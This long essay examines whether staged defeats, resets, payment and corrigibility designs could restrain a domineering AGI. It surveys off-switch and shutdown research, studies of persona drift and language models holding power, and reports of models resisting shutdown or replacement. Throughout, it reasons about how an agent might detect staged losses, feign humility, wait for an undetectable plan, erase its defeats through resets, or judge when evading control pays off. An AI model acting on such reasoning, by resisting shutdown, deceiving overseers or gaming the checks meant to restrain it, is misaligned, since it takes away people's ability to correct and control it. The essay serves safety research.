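Byrnes isn't sure that designers could leave spite out of an AGI without causing other problems. He says people understand others partly by briefly simulating their feelings, so an AGI that lacked a major emotion might misread people who have it. He thinks designers might have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training.

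The drives he would keep also carry risks. An agent with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would care about their pleasure but not their wishes. Approval Reward counters this by leading people to take pride in following norms and respecting what others want. But it also makes people seek admiration, and a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into giving it. The wish for prestige could therefore lead to something as bad as dominance, even in an agent with no desire to be feared.

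### Whether decency needs the risk of being caught

If approval is what keeps people decent, a very powerful AGI might behave well only while someone could still catch it misbehaving. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time and presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He imagines this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A much more capable AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they have roughly equal power and can shame one another.

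The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Some try to behave as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving. The pessimist grants that this sort of pride may work for a while, but thinks it needs occasional real experiences of approval and of getting caught. People start behaving badly or strangely when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others.

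The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, who had "plenty of power for 30 years yet stayed pretty sane and humble". His party held every seat in parliament from 1968 until it lost a by-election in 1981, so if Byrnes is right about him, he stayed humble with very few defeats. But Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and not everyone would call him humble. His power also wasn't absolute, as Byrnes acknowledges, and he is only one leader, so his example can't settle the question.

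The optimist can draw a better argument from the same example. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but annoying people by disagreeing in public hardly bothers him if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be the honest and correct person he takes pride in being. He thinks such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in an agent whose motives develop in the right way.

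He also warns against mistaking caution for kindness. A ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would "just wait until it has a really good plan". A series of defeats could make such an AGI start fewer contests and look humbler without changing its aims.

If the pessimist is right, designers should arrange for the AGI to be caught cheating rather than to lose. They could give it chances to cheat that look safe to it, then expose it whenever it takes one. A staged defeat is a poor substitute because it punishes an AGI that behaved well as much as one that behaved badly.

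Defeats and resets both assume that experience can still change how the AGI feels about things. This assumption runs into what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system trains the AGI's gut reactions by labelling its actions good or bad. If the training never stops, new technologies will eventually take the AGI into situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes finds both options unappealing but, if he has to choose, leans towards continuing to update, partly because people's own reactions already keep updating.

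Scheduled defeats work only if the AGI's gut reactions keep changing. If they were fixed, the AGI could remember a defeat and plan around it without becoming any humbler. But if they keep changing, later victories will change them too. The AGI might also learn to seem humbled without becoming humble. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, because an agent can see at once how other people react to it. The same is probably true of humility.

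Byrnes's preferred alternative, which doesn't involve defeats, is to build an AGI that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. He hopes it would come to admire honest, insightful people and then take pride in being like them. Such an AGI might welcome correction, since being shown a mistake would relieve its confusion. Byrnes says he is still hazy on how this works in people and that his plan is very far from complete.

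### How many defeats it would take

The simple learning rule gives a rough idea of how many staged defeats an AGI would need. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how a future AGI would learn. V is again the agent's expected chance of winning.

In the long run, V's average equals the share of contests the agent wins. If designers stage one loss in every twenty contests and the agent wins the rest, V averages 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1 and evenly spaced losses, V drops to about 0.89 after each loss and climbs back to about 0.98 before the next. Lowering the average to 0.6 would take four losses in every ten contests.

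The effect of a single defeat wears off quickly. At the same learning rate, a loss lowers V from 0.90 to 0.81, and seven straight wins raise it back above 0.90. An AGI that worked much faster than people might win seven contests within minutes.

The agent may also suspect that its designers arranged the loss. If it is 90 per cent sure of this and so gives the loss a tenth of the usual weight, V falls only from 0.90 to 0.891, and a single win more than makes up for it. Discounting losses also biases the long-run average upward.

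| Share of contests that designers make the agent lose (per cent) | Long-run V if the agent believes the losses | Long-run V if it is 90 per cent sure they are staged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Designers would have trouble avoiding this problem. The most convincing losses would come in the AGI's real work, but nobody would want an AGI that failed at four tasks in ten. If designers held special contests instead, the AGI could more easily tell that the results didn't matter. Designers could program it to learn more from losses than from wins, since the effects of winning and losing seem to be partly separate even in mice. But designers with that much control could also lower V directly, without staging any defeats.

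The AGI's drive could stay strong even if V were low. V is what the agent expects, whereas the reward function determines what it finds rewarding. In the design that Byrnes assumes, the reward function is code that programmers write, and losing a contest doesn't change it. If programmers had included a wish to be feared, the AGI might, after enough defeats, stop trying to intimidate the people who had beaten it. But it would still find being feared rewarding, so it would have a reason to try again with someone weaker.

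### Losing to an equal

The agent couldn't dismiss a real loss as staged. Few people could beat a very capable AGI, but a copy of it could. Programs that learn by self-play already lose this way. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. One side's win is the other's loss, so the average result is 0.5, counting a draw as half a win. That average doesn't change as the program gets stronger, because its opponent improves just as fast.

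Self-play therefore supplies many real losses very easily, and keeps V at 0.5 without anyone deceiving the agent. But 0.5 is the agent's chance of beating its equal. An agent that kept separate estimates for different opponents could expect to win half its games against copies and nearly all its games against people. If it used one estimate for everyone, it would at first expect people to beat it half the time, but sixteen straight wins over them, at a learning rate of 0.1, would raise V from 0.5 to above 0.9.

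Losing a game also needn't affect how an agent treats others. A loss in self-play makes the moves that led to it less likely next time, so the agent learns to play better. AlphaZero has no social motives for a loss to change. People have such motives, but *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* found little consistent effect of recent results even on players' next games, let alone on their behaviour away from the board.

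A humanlike AGI might mind a loss more if someone it admired was watching, because Approval Reward would make that person's lower opinion of it unpleasant. The AGI could respond by becoming more modest, but it could equally conclude that people admire winners and try harder to win. For it to learn restraint from the loss, spectators would have to disapprove of how it had treated its opponent.

Equals might be more useful as critics. If the pessimist is right that shame works only among agents of comparable power, a group of similar AGIs could catch and shame one another when people no longer could, much as !Kung hunters keep one another in check. This would protect people only if the AGIs disapproved of mistreating people, and identical copies might all miss the same faults.

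### What a reset erases

The effect of a reset depends on what designers erase, not on whether the agent believes or cares about a result. Today's language models store what they learned in training in their weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Many also have a memory of saved notes, and all use the text of the current conversation. A future AGI might store things differently, but would probably have some equivalent of each.

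| What designers erase | What survives | How the old behaviour could return |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Weights and saved notes | A similar situation brings it out again |
| The conversation and saved notes | Weights | The agent acts on habits from training and records new wins |
| Weights, by restoring an earlier copy or starting afresh | The reward function, and any stored experience | The agent learns it again from old records or new wins |

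None of these resets removes the agent from its position. If an AGI managed a company before a reset, it would still manage it afterwards, and employees who had learned to defer to it would probably keep deferring. It would soon start winning again for the same reasons.

Engineers have used resets for years, but their aim has been to make agents better at their tasks. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn too much from their earliest experience and then can't make good use of what comes later. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After it had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then returned to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps of experience.

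The researchers then tried resetting agents at regular intervals. Depending on the algorithm, they reset the last layer, the last few layers or the whole network to new random weights, but kept the stored past experience. This raised typical scores by between a quarter and a third on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, in one task within a few thousand steps. When the researchers also erased the stored experience, performance was much worse.

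These results are partly encouraging for anyone hoping to restrain an AGI. An agent stuck in its early lessons is a little like a leader who has stopped listening, and a reset made such agents able to learn from new evidence again. But the agents also relearned their old skills from the stored records. When Nikishin and colleagues gave a new agent the records of one that had failed, it learned quickly from them. If the records showed that intimidation had worked, a reset AGI could relearn intimidation too, and might end up better at it. Erasing the records would prevent this, but it would also remove much of what makes the agent useful.

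### Resets and persona drift

Language models offer a more recent test of partial resets, because their behaviour can change during a long conversation. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a gradual move away from the character the developer trained the model to present. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talked to itself.

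Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for drift in 57 real working sessions with coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the original. Models that deny having preferences in a new chat often named a favourite. The main comparison used one long session. After it, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 3, than after meaningless text of the same length.

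When a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction. This partial reset had almost no effect on drift, with an average change of 0.03 points across 169 compactions. Drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and declined slightly after that. Text from an unrelated or shuffled session caused about as much drift as the real history. Starting a new conversation would remove the drift, but it would probably return soon after the agent started work.

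A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without preferences worked far better than compaction, restoring the usual manner in nearly all the models. The average size of the drift depended heavily on which AI model judged the answers, so the comparisons are more reliable than the amounts. The results also concern behaviour such as naming a favourite programming language, which is very different from dominating others.

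In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of each of three models that separates its usual assistant character from other roles. The models stayed close to that character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted in philosophical discussions about AI and with emotionally vulnerable users. A model's position along this direction depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. If dominance in an AGI worked the same way, erasing its history would help only until someone put it in the same situation again.

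The researchers also tried a continuous limit instead of a reset. Whenever a model's activity moved too far from the assistant end, they pushed it back to a set minimum. In two models, this cut harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around the safety training by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering performance on the tests they used. A limit like this doesn't change the agent's memory or skills, and it doesn't wear off between resets. To use one against dominance, researchers would first have to find where dominance shows up inside the AGI, and nobody has done that.

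### How language models react to losing

No published experiment seems to have given an AI agent power and a long run of wins, made it lose, and then measured whether it treated others better. The nearest experiments use language models, which aren't brain-like AGIs. The models' weights stay fixed during the experiments, so a defeat can affect them only through the text of the conversation.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine. Each started with $100 and could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so a player lost 10 cents on average for every dollar bet. Models that had to bet $10 a round went bankrupt in at most 3 per cent of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5 to 72 per cent.

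After a loss, models that could choose their stake raised the share of their money that they bet by 58 per cent on average. With a fixed $10 stake, the share rose by 10 per cent because $10 was a larger part of what remained. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers counted any fall in the share as zero. This can inflate only the 58 per cent figure, since a fixed stake is always a larger share after a loss. Models also bet a larger share after a win, but the increase was only 28 per cent.

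A further test on one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared how it responded to losses when it could and couldn't change its stake. With the stake fixed at $70, it usually stopped at its first loss and went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games. When it could choose a stake of up to $70 each round, it kept playing for about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85 per cent. The effect was much weaker in a similar comparison with another small model, Gemma-2-9B, where bankruptcies rose from 1 to 15 per cent.

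The same loss therefore made LLaMA give up under one rule and try to win its money back under another. The people who lost in Buser's study similarly chose harder targets and then missed them. These results suggest that anyone who imposes a defeat on an AGI should also limit what it can stake afterwards. But LLaMA lost to a slot machine rather than a rival, and reckless gambling doesn't necessarily show that a model is domineering.

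Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, did use rivals, having models debate one another and warning them that the loser would be "removed from the platform". The threat made the models boast and attack one another more, especially on questions without a right answer. Afterwards the researchers told each of four models that it had won, and separately that it had lost, and gave it a questionnaire each time.

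Nearly all the answers accepted defeat, but the models differed in other ways. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the other debaters in 40 per cent of its answers after winning and 97 per cent after losing, which looks like humility. OpenAI's o3 blamed the rules for its excessive competitiveness 7 per cent of the time after winning and 86 per cent after losing. Claude Opus 4 did the opposite, blaming the rules in 42 per cent of its answers after winning and 2 per cent after losing. These are only answers to a questionnaire, and the researchers didn't check whether the models behaved differently in a later debate.

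### What happens when models hold power

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation more directly. Groups of five models played a game in which each model received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each model did best by keeping its own tokens. A manager could see what each model had contributed and punish or reward the models. Some groups kept one manager throughout, some elected a manager every five rounds, and the rest passed the job to the next model every round.

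Having any kind of manager greatly increased cooperation among models that otherwise contributed little. Permanent managers increased it most, followed by elected ones and then rotating ones. Rotation may therefore have a drawback among AI agents too, though the researchers ran each version only five times and gave no margins of error. They measured contributions, not whether managers became harsher the longer they served, so the experiment doesn't show whether rotation restrained anyone.

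Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. The challengers split the vote, so the manager usually won without majority support. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits, although their own rotating managers did worst on cooperation. Three models that had never offered private deals to win the job began offering them when it came with a salary, and deals became less common when the job cost the manager tokens. Making a position less valuable may reduce competition for it among AI agents, as it might among presidents.

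Holding a powerful position can matter more than any record of winning. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same model shared a pool of money that doubled after each round, up to $120. In some games all four had equal rights, and in others one was a king, who chose last and could take everything left. With equal rights, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run for five of the six models in the main results. With a king, it lasted all twelve rounds in every run for GPT-4o, in two of five runs for o3, and in none for the other four models.

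Borah had given these kings their role without their winning anything, so they had no built-up confidence for a defeat to reduce. Limiting the leader's power worked better, at least for some models. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run when the leader was a boss who could take no more than $30 a round, and none when the leader was a king. Leadership isn't always harmful. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found that groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders.

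Taking away an agent's title may not be enough to curb its dominance if it remains the most capable member of the group. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of models in which one was labeled the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The labels affected which model deferred when the two were identical, but when the weaker of two different models had the senior label, both deferred about equally often.

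A direct test would be easier with software than with people or mice, because researchers can copy an agent. They could train one with a known drive to dominate, let it win for a long time, and then make several identical copies. One copy would lose to a real equal, another would lose a staged contest, a third would be reset, and the rest would continue as before. The researchers would then put each copy in charge of weaker agents and compare how the copies treated them, first straight away and then after they had started winning again.

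## Whether a capable agent would avoid its defeats and resets

An AGI that expected its designers to arrange a defeat or a reset would face much the same choice as a president nearing a term limit. The argument that it would try to escape has four steps:

1. The agent has aims that reach beyond the present.
2. A defeat or reset would hinder those aims.
3. The agent foresees this.
4. The agent can prevent the defeat or reset at an acceptable cost.

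An agent could have reason to avoid defeats and resets even if it neither feared death nor enjoyed power. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that an advanced AI trained to maximise reward has a strong incentive, given the chance, to take control away from people who are going to withhold that reward. An imposed defeat withholds reward from any agent that is rewarded for winning. The researchers think long-term planning agents generally have the same incentive, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones would probably not reveal it. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents.

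### How well each step holds

An agent that cares only about its current move has no reason to avoid a later defeat or reset, so designers could in principle prevent the problem by building agents that way. But much of what people would want from an AGI, such as running a company for a year, requires it to care about next month. A humanlike AGI that took pride in its reputation would also care about the future.

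Whether a defeat or reset hinders an agent's aims depends on the kind of defeat or reset. Losing a practice match barely affects an agent unless it dislikes losing. A reset that erases a week of notes sets it back a week's work. But a reset might also help. The agents that Nikishin and colleagues reset went on to score higher, so an agent that wanted high scores could reasonably ask to be reset.

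An agent has far more reason to avoid a reset that changes what it wants. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent with a given goal will usually achieve more of it if its future self still has that goal. It therefore has reason to resist a change even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. An AGI that enjoyed being feared could understand why people wanted to remove that enjoyment and still have a reason to stop them.

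An agent can easily foresee a defeat that follows a schedule. But it can also learn to avoid interference by trial and error, without planning to resist. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, and it earns no points. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The paper also cites a program, described by Tom Murphy in 2013, that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

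The Tetris program could avoid defeat only because it had a pause button. An agent's ability to act varies more between systems than any other part of the argument, and it grows with capability. Avoiding a defeat takes less power than avoiding a reset, because an agent can win or choose weaker opponents.

### Why an uncertain agent might accept a stop

Most replies to the argument are theoretical, and the best known is a game between a person and a robot. In the version in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

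Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows what she wants, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good.

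The robot has to allow for human mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 4. If she makes it two-fifths of the time, waiting is worth 2, no better than acting at once. With these payoffs, the robot should defer as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot 95 per cent sure of its plan would therefore defer only to someone wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

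Later work supports the general pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, whatever the robot believes and however the person errs, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty isn't always enough.

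A long run of success tends to remove uncertainty, which is a problem for anyone hoping to restrain a winner. A robot whose last 500 plans all pleased people has good reason to think the next one will too. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt itself more than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from.

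Scheduled defeats and resets also give an agent a reason to avoid them. If designers tossed a coin to stop half of the robot's plans, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of stop to a lightning strike, because it carries no information about whether the plan was bad. Much the same is true of a reset every Sunday, a loss in every twentieth contest, and a term limit.

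A robot might still accept a schedule of resets if it trusted the people who wrote it. They might know, for example, that agents with long winning records go wrong in ways the agents can't notice. The robot would then learn something from the decision to have a schedule, though not from any single reset. But it would have to keep trusting that decision each Sunday, even when its own evidence suggested nothing was wrong.

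The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more elsewhere and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that an AI may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and investigate the question, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

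### Paying an agent to be stopped

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They reduce the problem to a single shutdown button and list five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent or cause a press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. When the button has not been pressed, it should do its normal work. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five requirements.

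An agent could be rewarded for shutting down, but it's hard to get the amount right. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from continuing to run. If it gets 4 points for shutting down, it will give up as much as 6 points to stop people from pressing a shutdown button they would otherwise certainly press. If it gets 15, it will give up as much as 5 points to get the button pressed, and might do something harmful so that people press it. Rewards for losing would have the same problem. An agent would avoid contests if the reward were too small and lose on purpose if it were too large, in which case it would learn nothing about its strength.

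*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone, and the shutdown would also warn people about what it could do. The paper argues that the danger of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. Even so, resets would be a poor way to restrain an agent that wanted them, because it could get one by behaving badly.

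Another approach is to give the agent exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would have got by carrying on. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong set out an early form of this idea in *Utility indifference* (2010). Soares and colleagues prove that, in their version, the agent will shut down when told to and won't give up any progress on its normal goal to change the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. They also found two serious faults.

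One problem with making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button is that it won't make any effort to preserve the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a tiny delay in its work to add code that stops the machinery when the button is pressed. Similarly, an AGI indifferent to its own resets could build helpers that nobody could reset.

The other fault is that the agent can have a reason to cause the button to be pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent values every action as if nobody will press the button. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values the toss at 10. It therefore has a reason to build the arm, even though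 the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

Penalizing resistance doesn't help much either. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with a motive to resist would search for methods the penalties didn't cover. They compare adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster because it burns the bread.

### Agents with no motive to resist

Orseau and Armstrong change how the agent learns instead of compensating it for interruptions. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily overrides the agent's behaviour, but the agent keeps learning as if nobody would interrupt it again.

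Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best move available afterwards, even if people force the agent to do something else, so interruptions don't bias its estimates. Sarsa uses the move that actually followed, including forced ones, so it learns to avoid places where people tend to interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa removes this tendency. The proofs require some attempted interruptions to fail while the agent is still learning, though these failures can become increasingly rare.

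The scheme assumes that designers have written a correct reward function and only need to step in now and then. With a domineering AGI, the reward function might be at fault, and interrupting the AGI wouldn't fix it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions for later work. If an agent will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night, people want it to finish or hand over its tasks beforehand, but an agent that expects no interruptions won't do that. They think this may need a completely different solution. An AGI that managed a company and was due for a reset on Friday would pose the same problem.

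In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would rather make five products than three before a shutdown on Tuesday. But it has no preference between running until Tuesday and running until Friday, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay the shutdown. To use this for resets, designers would have to make the agent treat a reset as the end of its run, even though software with the same name would carry on afterwards.

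### The dilemma

These designs work because the interruption doesn't matter to the agent. An imposed defeat, by contrast, has to matter if it is to humble the agent, but that gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Fan and colleagues found both effects in mice. Forced losses lowered the rank of dominant mice, and in another test, high-ranking mice most strongly avoided the chamber where they had been put after losing.

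An agent can learn from a loss without wanting to avoid it, which weakens the dilemma somewhat. A forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine will revise her methods without wanting to prevent the rain. Under the simple learning rule, a loss lowers an agent's expected chance of winning whether or not the agent minds losing. An agent that wanted accurate estimates might even welcome a real contest against an equal, for the same reason that the uncertain robot welcomes its off switch.

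This distinction doesn't help the case for staged losses, which are misleading evidence. An agent that wanted accurate estimates would have reason to avoid or discount them. Evidence alone may not make an agent humble, since the agent could choose its fights more carefully without changing its aims. A loss would probably change how the agent treated others only if it brought something the agent disliked, such as the disapproval of people it admired. The agent would then have a reason to avoid the loss, or at least to hide it from those people.

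Designers might try to make an AGI indifferent to resets but sensitive to ordinary defeats. People could then reset it whenever they liked, and it would still learn from its defeats. This is promising for resets, because a reset can work without giving the agent a reason to avoid it. People could also repeat resets often enough to keep up with an agent that relearned its old habits.

The defeats are harder to preserve, and the coin example shows how defeats and resets could interfere with each other. Suppose a win is worth 10 to the agent, a loss is worth 0 and the odds are even. If designers had used Armstrong's method of compensation to make the agent indifferent to resets, it would value the contest at 5. If it could arrange for a reset to follow every loss, it would value the contest at 10. It would therefore have a reason to erase its defeats, which were supposed to restrain it. Soares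 and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this, but they leave the details to future work.

Even without that fault, the agent would want to avoid losing. This is often harmless, because the usual way to avoid losing is to play well. But people who hate losing also intimidate opponents or stop playing strong ones, and a humanlike AGI might do the same.

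### Paying cautious agents to cooperate

Giving the agent something to lose could also make avoidance less attractive. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing time, and then paying them for their work. A risk-averse AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Even if its goals turned out wrong, it would prefer a fairly reliable wage to a gamble on taking over.

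Their recommended form of risk aversion gives wealth w, in dollars, a utility of

1 − e^(−αw)

α sets how cautious the agent is. Its utility rises quickly at first but can never exceed 1, so with α at 0.01 the entire universe is worth barely more to the agent than a few hundred dollars. If such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and people have a 51 per cent chance of paying what they promise, an offer of about $394 in total, or roughly 10 cents a day, would be enough to make it cooperate. An AI with no aversion to risk would want more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill would pay much more than the minimum, partly to allow for mistakes and partly because the AI might deserve it.

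Under the same formula, a president or an AGI needs a higher chance of success to gain from evading a limit than a risk-neutral agent would. Suppose staying is worth 100 and capture 0, as before, the exit value is 10, and α is 0.05. Exit then has a utility of 0.39 and staying has a utility of 0.99, so the agent needs a 40 per cent chance of success to justify an attempt. A risk-neutral agent needs 10 per cent.

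| Exit value | Chance of success needed by a risk-neutral agent (per cent) | Chance needed by a risk-averse agent (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 78 |
| 60 | 60 | 96 |

Caution and a decent exit therefore strengthen each other. But an agent that is 99 per cent sure of success passes every threshold in the table. Forethought acknowledges this limit, and hopes that people could pay earlier, weaker AIs to reveal their real goals and help make later ones safe. A careful agent might also cooperate until its chances improved.

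With this form of utility, an agent doesn't become bolder as it grows richer, so its winnings wouldn't weaken the restraint, but growing confidence still could. If an agent's real chance of evading a reset were 30 per cent but a run of victories had convinced it that the chance was 50 per cent, it would make the attempt at an exit value of 10.

It is also uncertain whether training could produce the right kind of caution. Nobody can safely train an AI by offering it real chances to take over the world, so caution learned on small gambles would have to carry over to enormous ones. In early experiments on language models reported by Thornley and MacAskill, it carried over substantially but imperfectly. Even the best models chose to rebel in about a third of the highest-stakes cases, which were hypothetical. An AI that already had ambitious aims might pretend to be cautious until training was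 over. Too much caution would also cause trouble, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn far more with some risk of not being paid.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that caution should be easier to train than good values. Trainers can calculate exactly which gamble a cautious agent should choose, but they often can't tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. The training also doesn't have to produce a precise degree of caution, since many degrees would give some protection. These are good reasons to try the method, but they don't show that an AI trained this way would stay cautious when it had a real opportunity to seize power.

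Training a humanlike AGI to be cautious about resources might still leave it reckless about status. Someone who enjoys being feared, for example, may not be able to buy that enjoyment with a modest wage.

Payment would also have to suit the type of brake. An AGI about to lose its memory, for example, might not care what its successor received. Thornley and MacAskill discuss a similar problem with copies of one AI, which might not care about one another's pay, and recommend paying each copy. The safest course might be to let the agent spend its money before a reset.

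Paying the AI also fits badly with staging its defeats. Payment works only if the AI believes what people promise, so Thornley and MacAskill recommend building a long record of honest dealing. Designers who secretly rigged contests would damage that record. If the AI's trust that it would be paid fell from 51 per cent to 49, no offer, however large, could outweigh an even chance of a successful rebellion.

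### What current systems do

In tests, some current models have resisted being shut down or replaced. This gives some empirical support to the argument that a capable agent would avoid its defeats and resets, although a model's behaviour in a test doesn't establish that it has lasting aims of its own.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made their retirement a little less final by committing to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences. Keeping the weights would raise the exit value, at very little cost, for a model that minded being erased for good. It would do much less for a model that wanted to go on working, because a stored copy can't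 pursue anything until someone runs it again.
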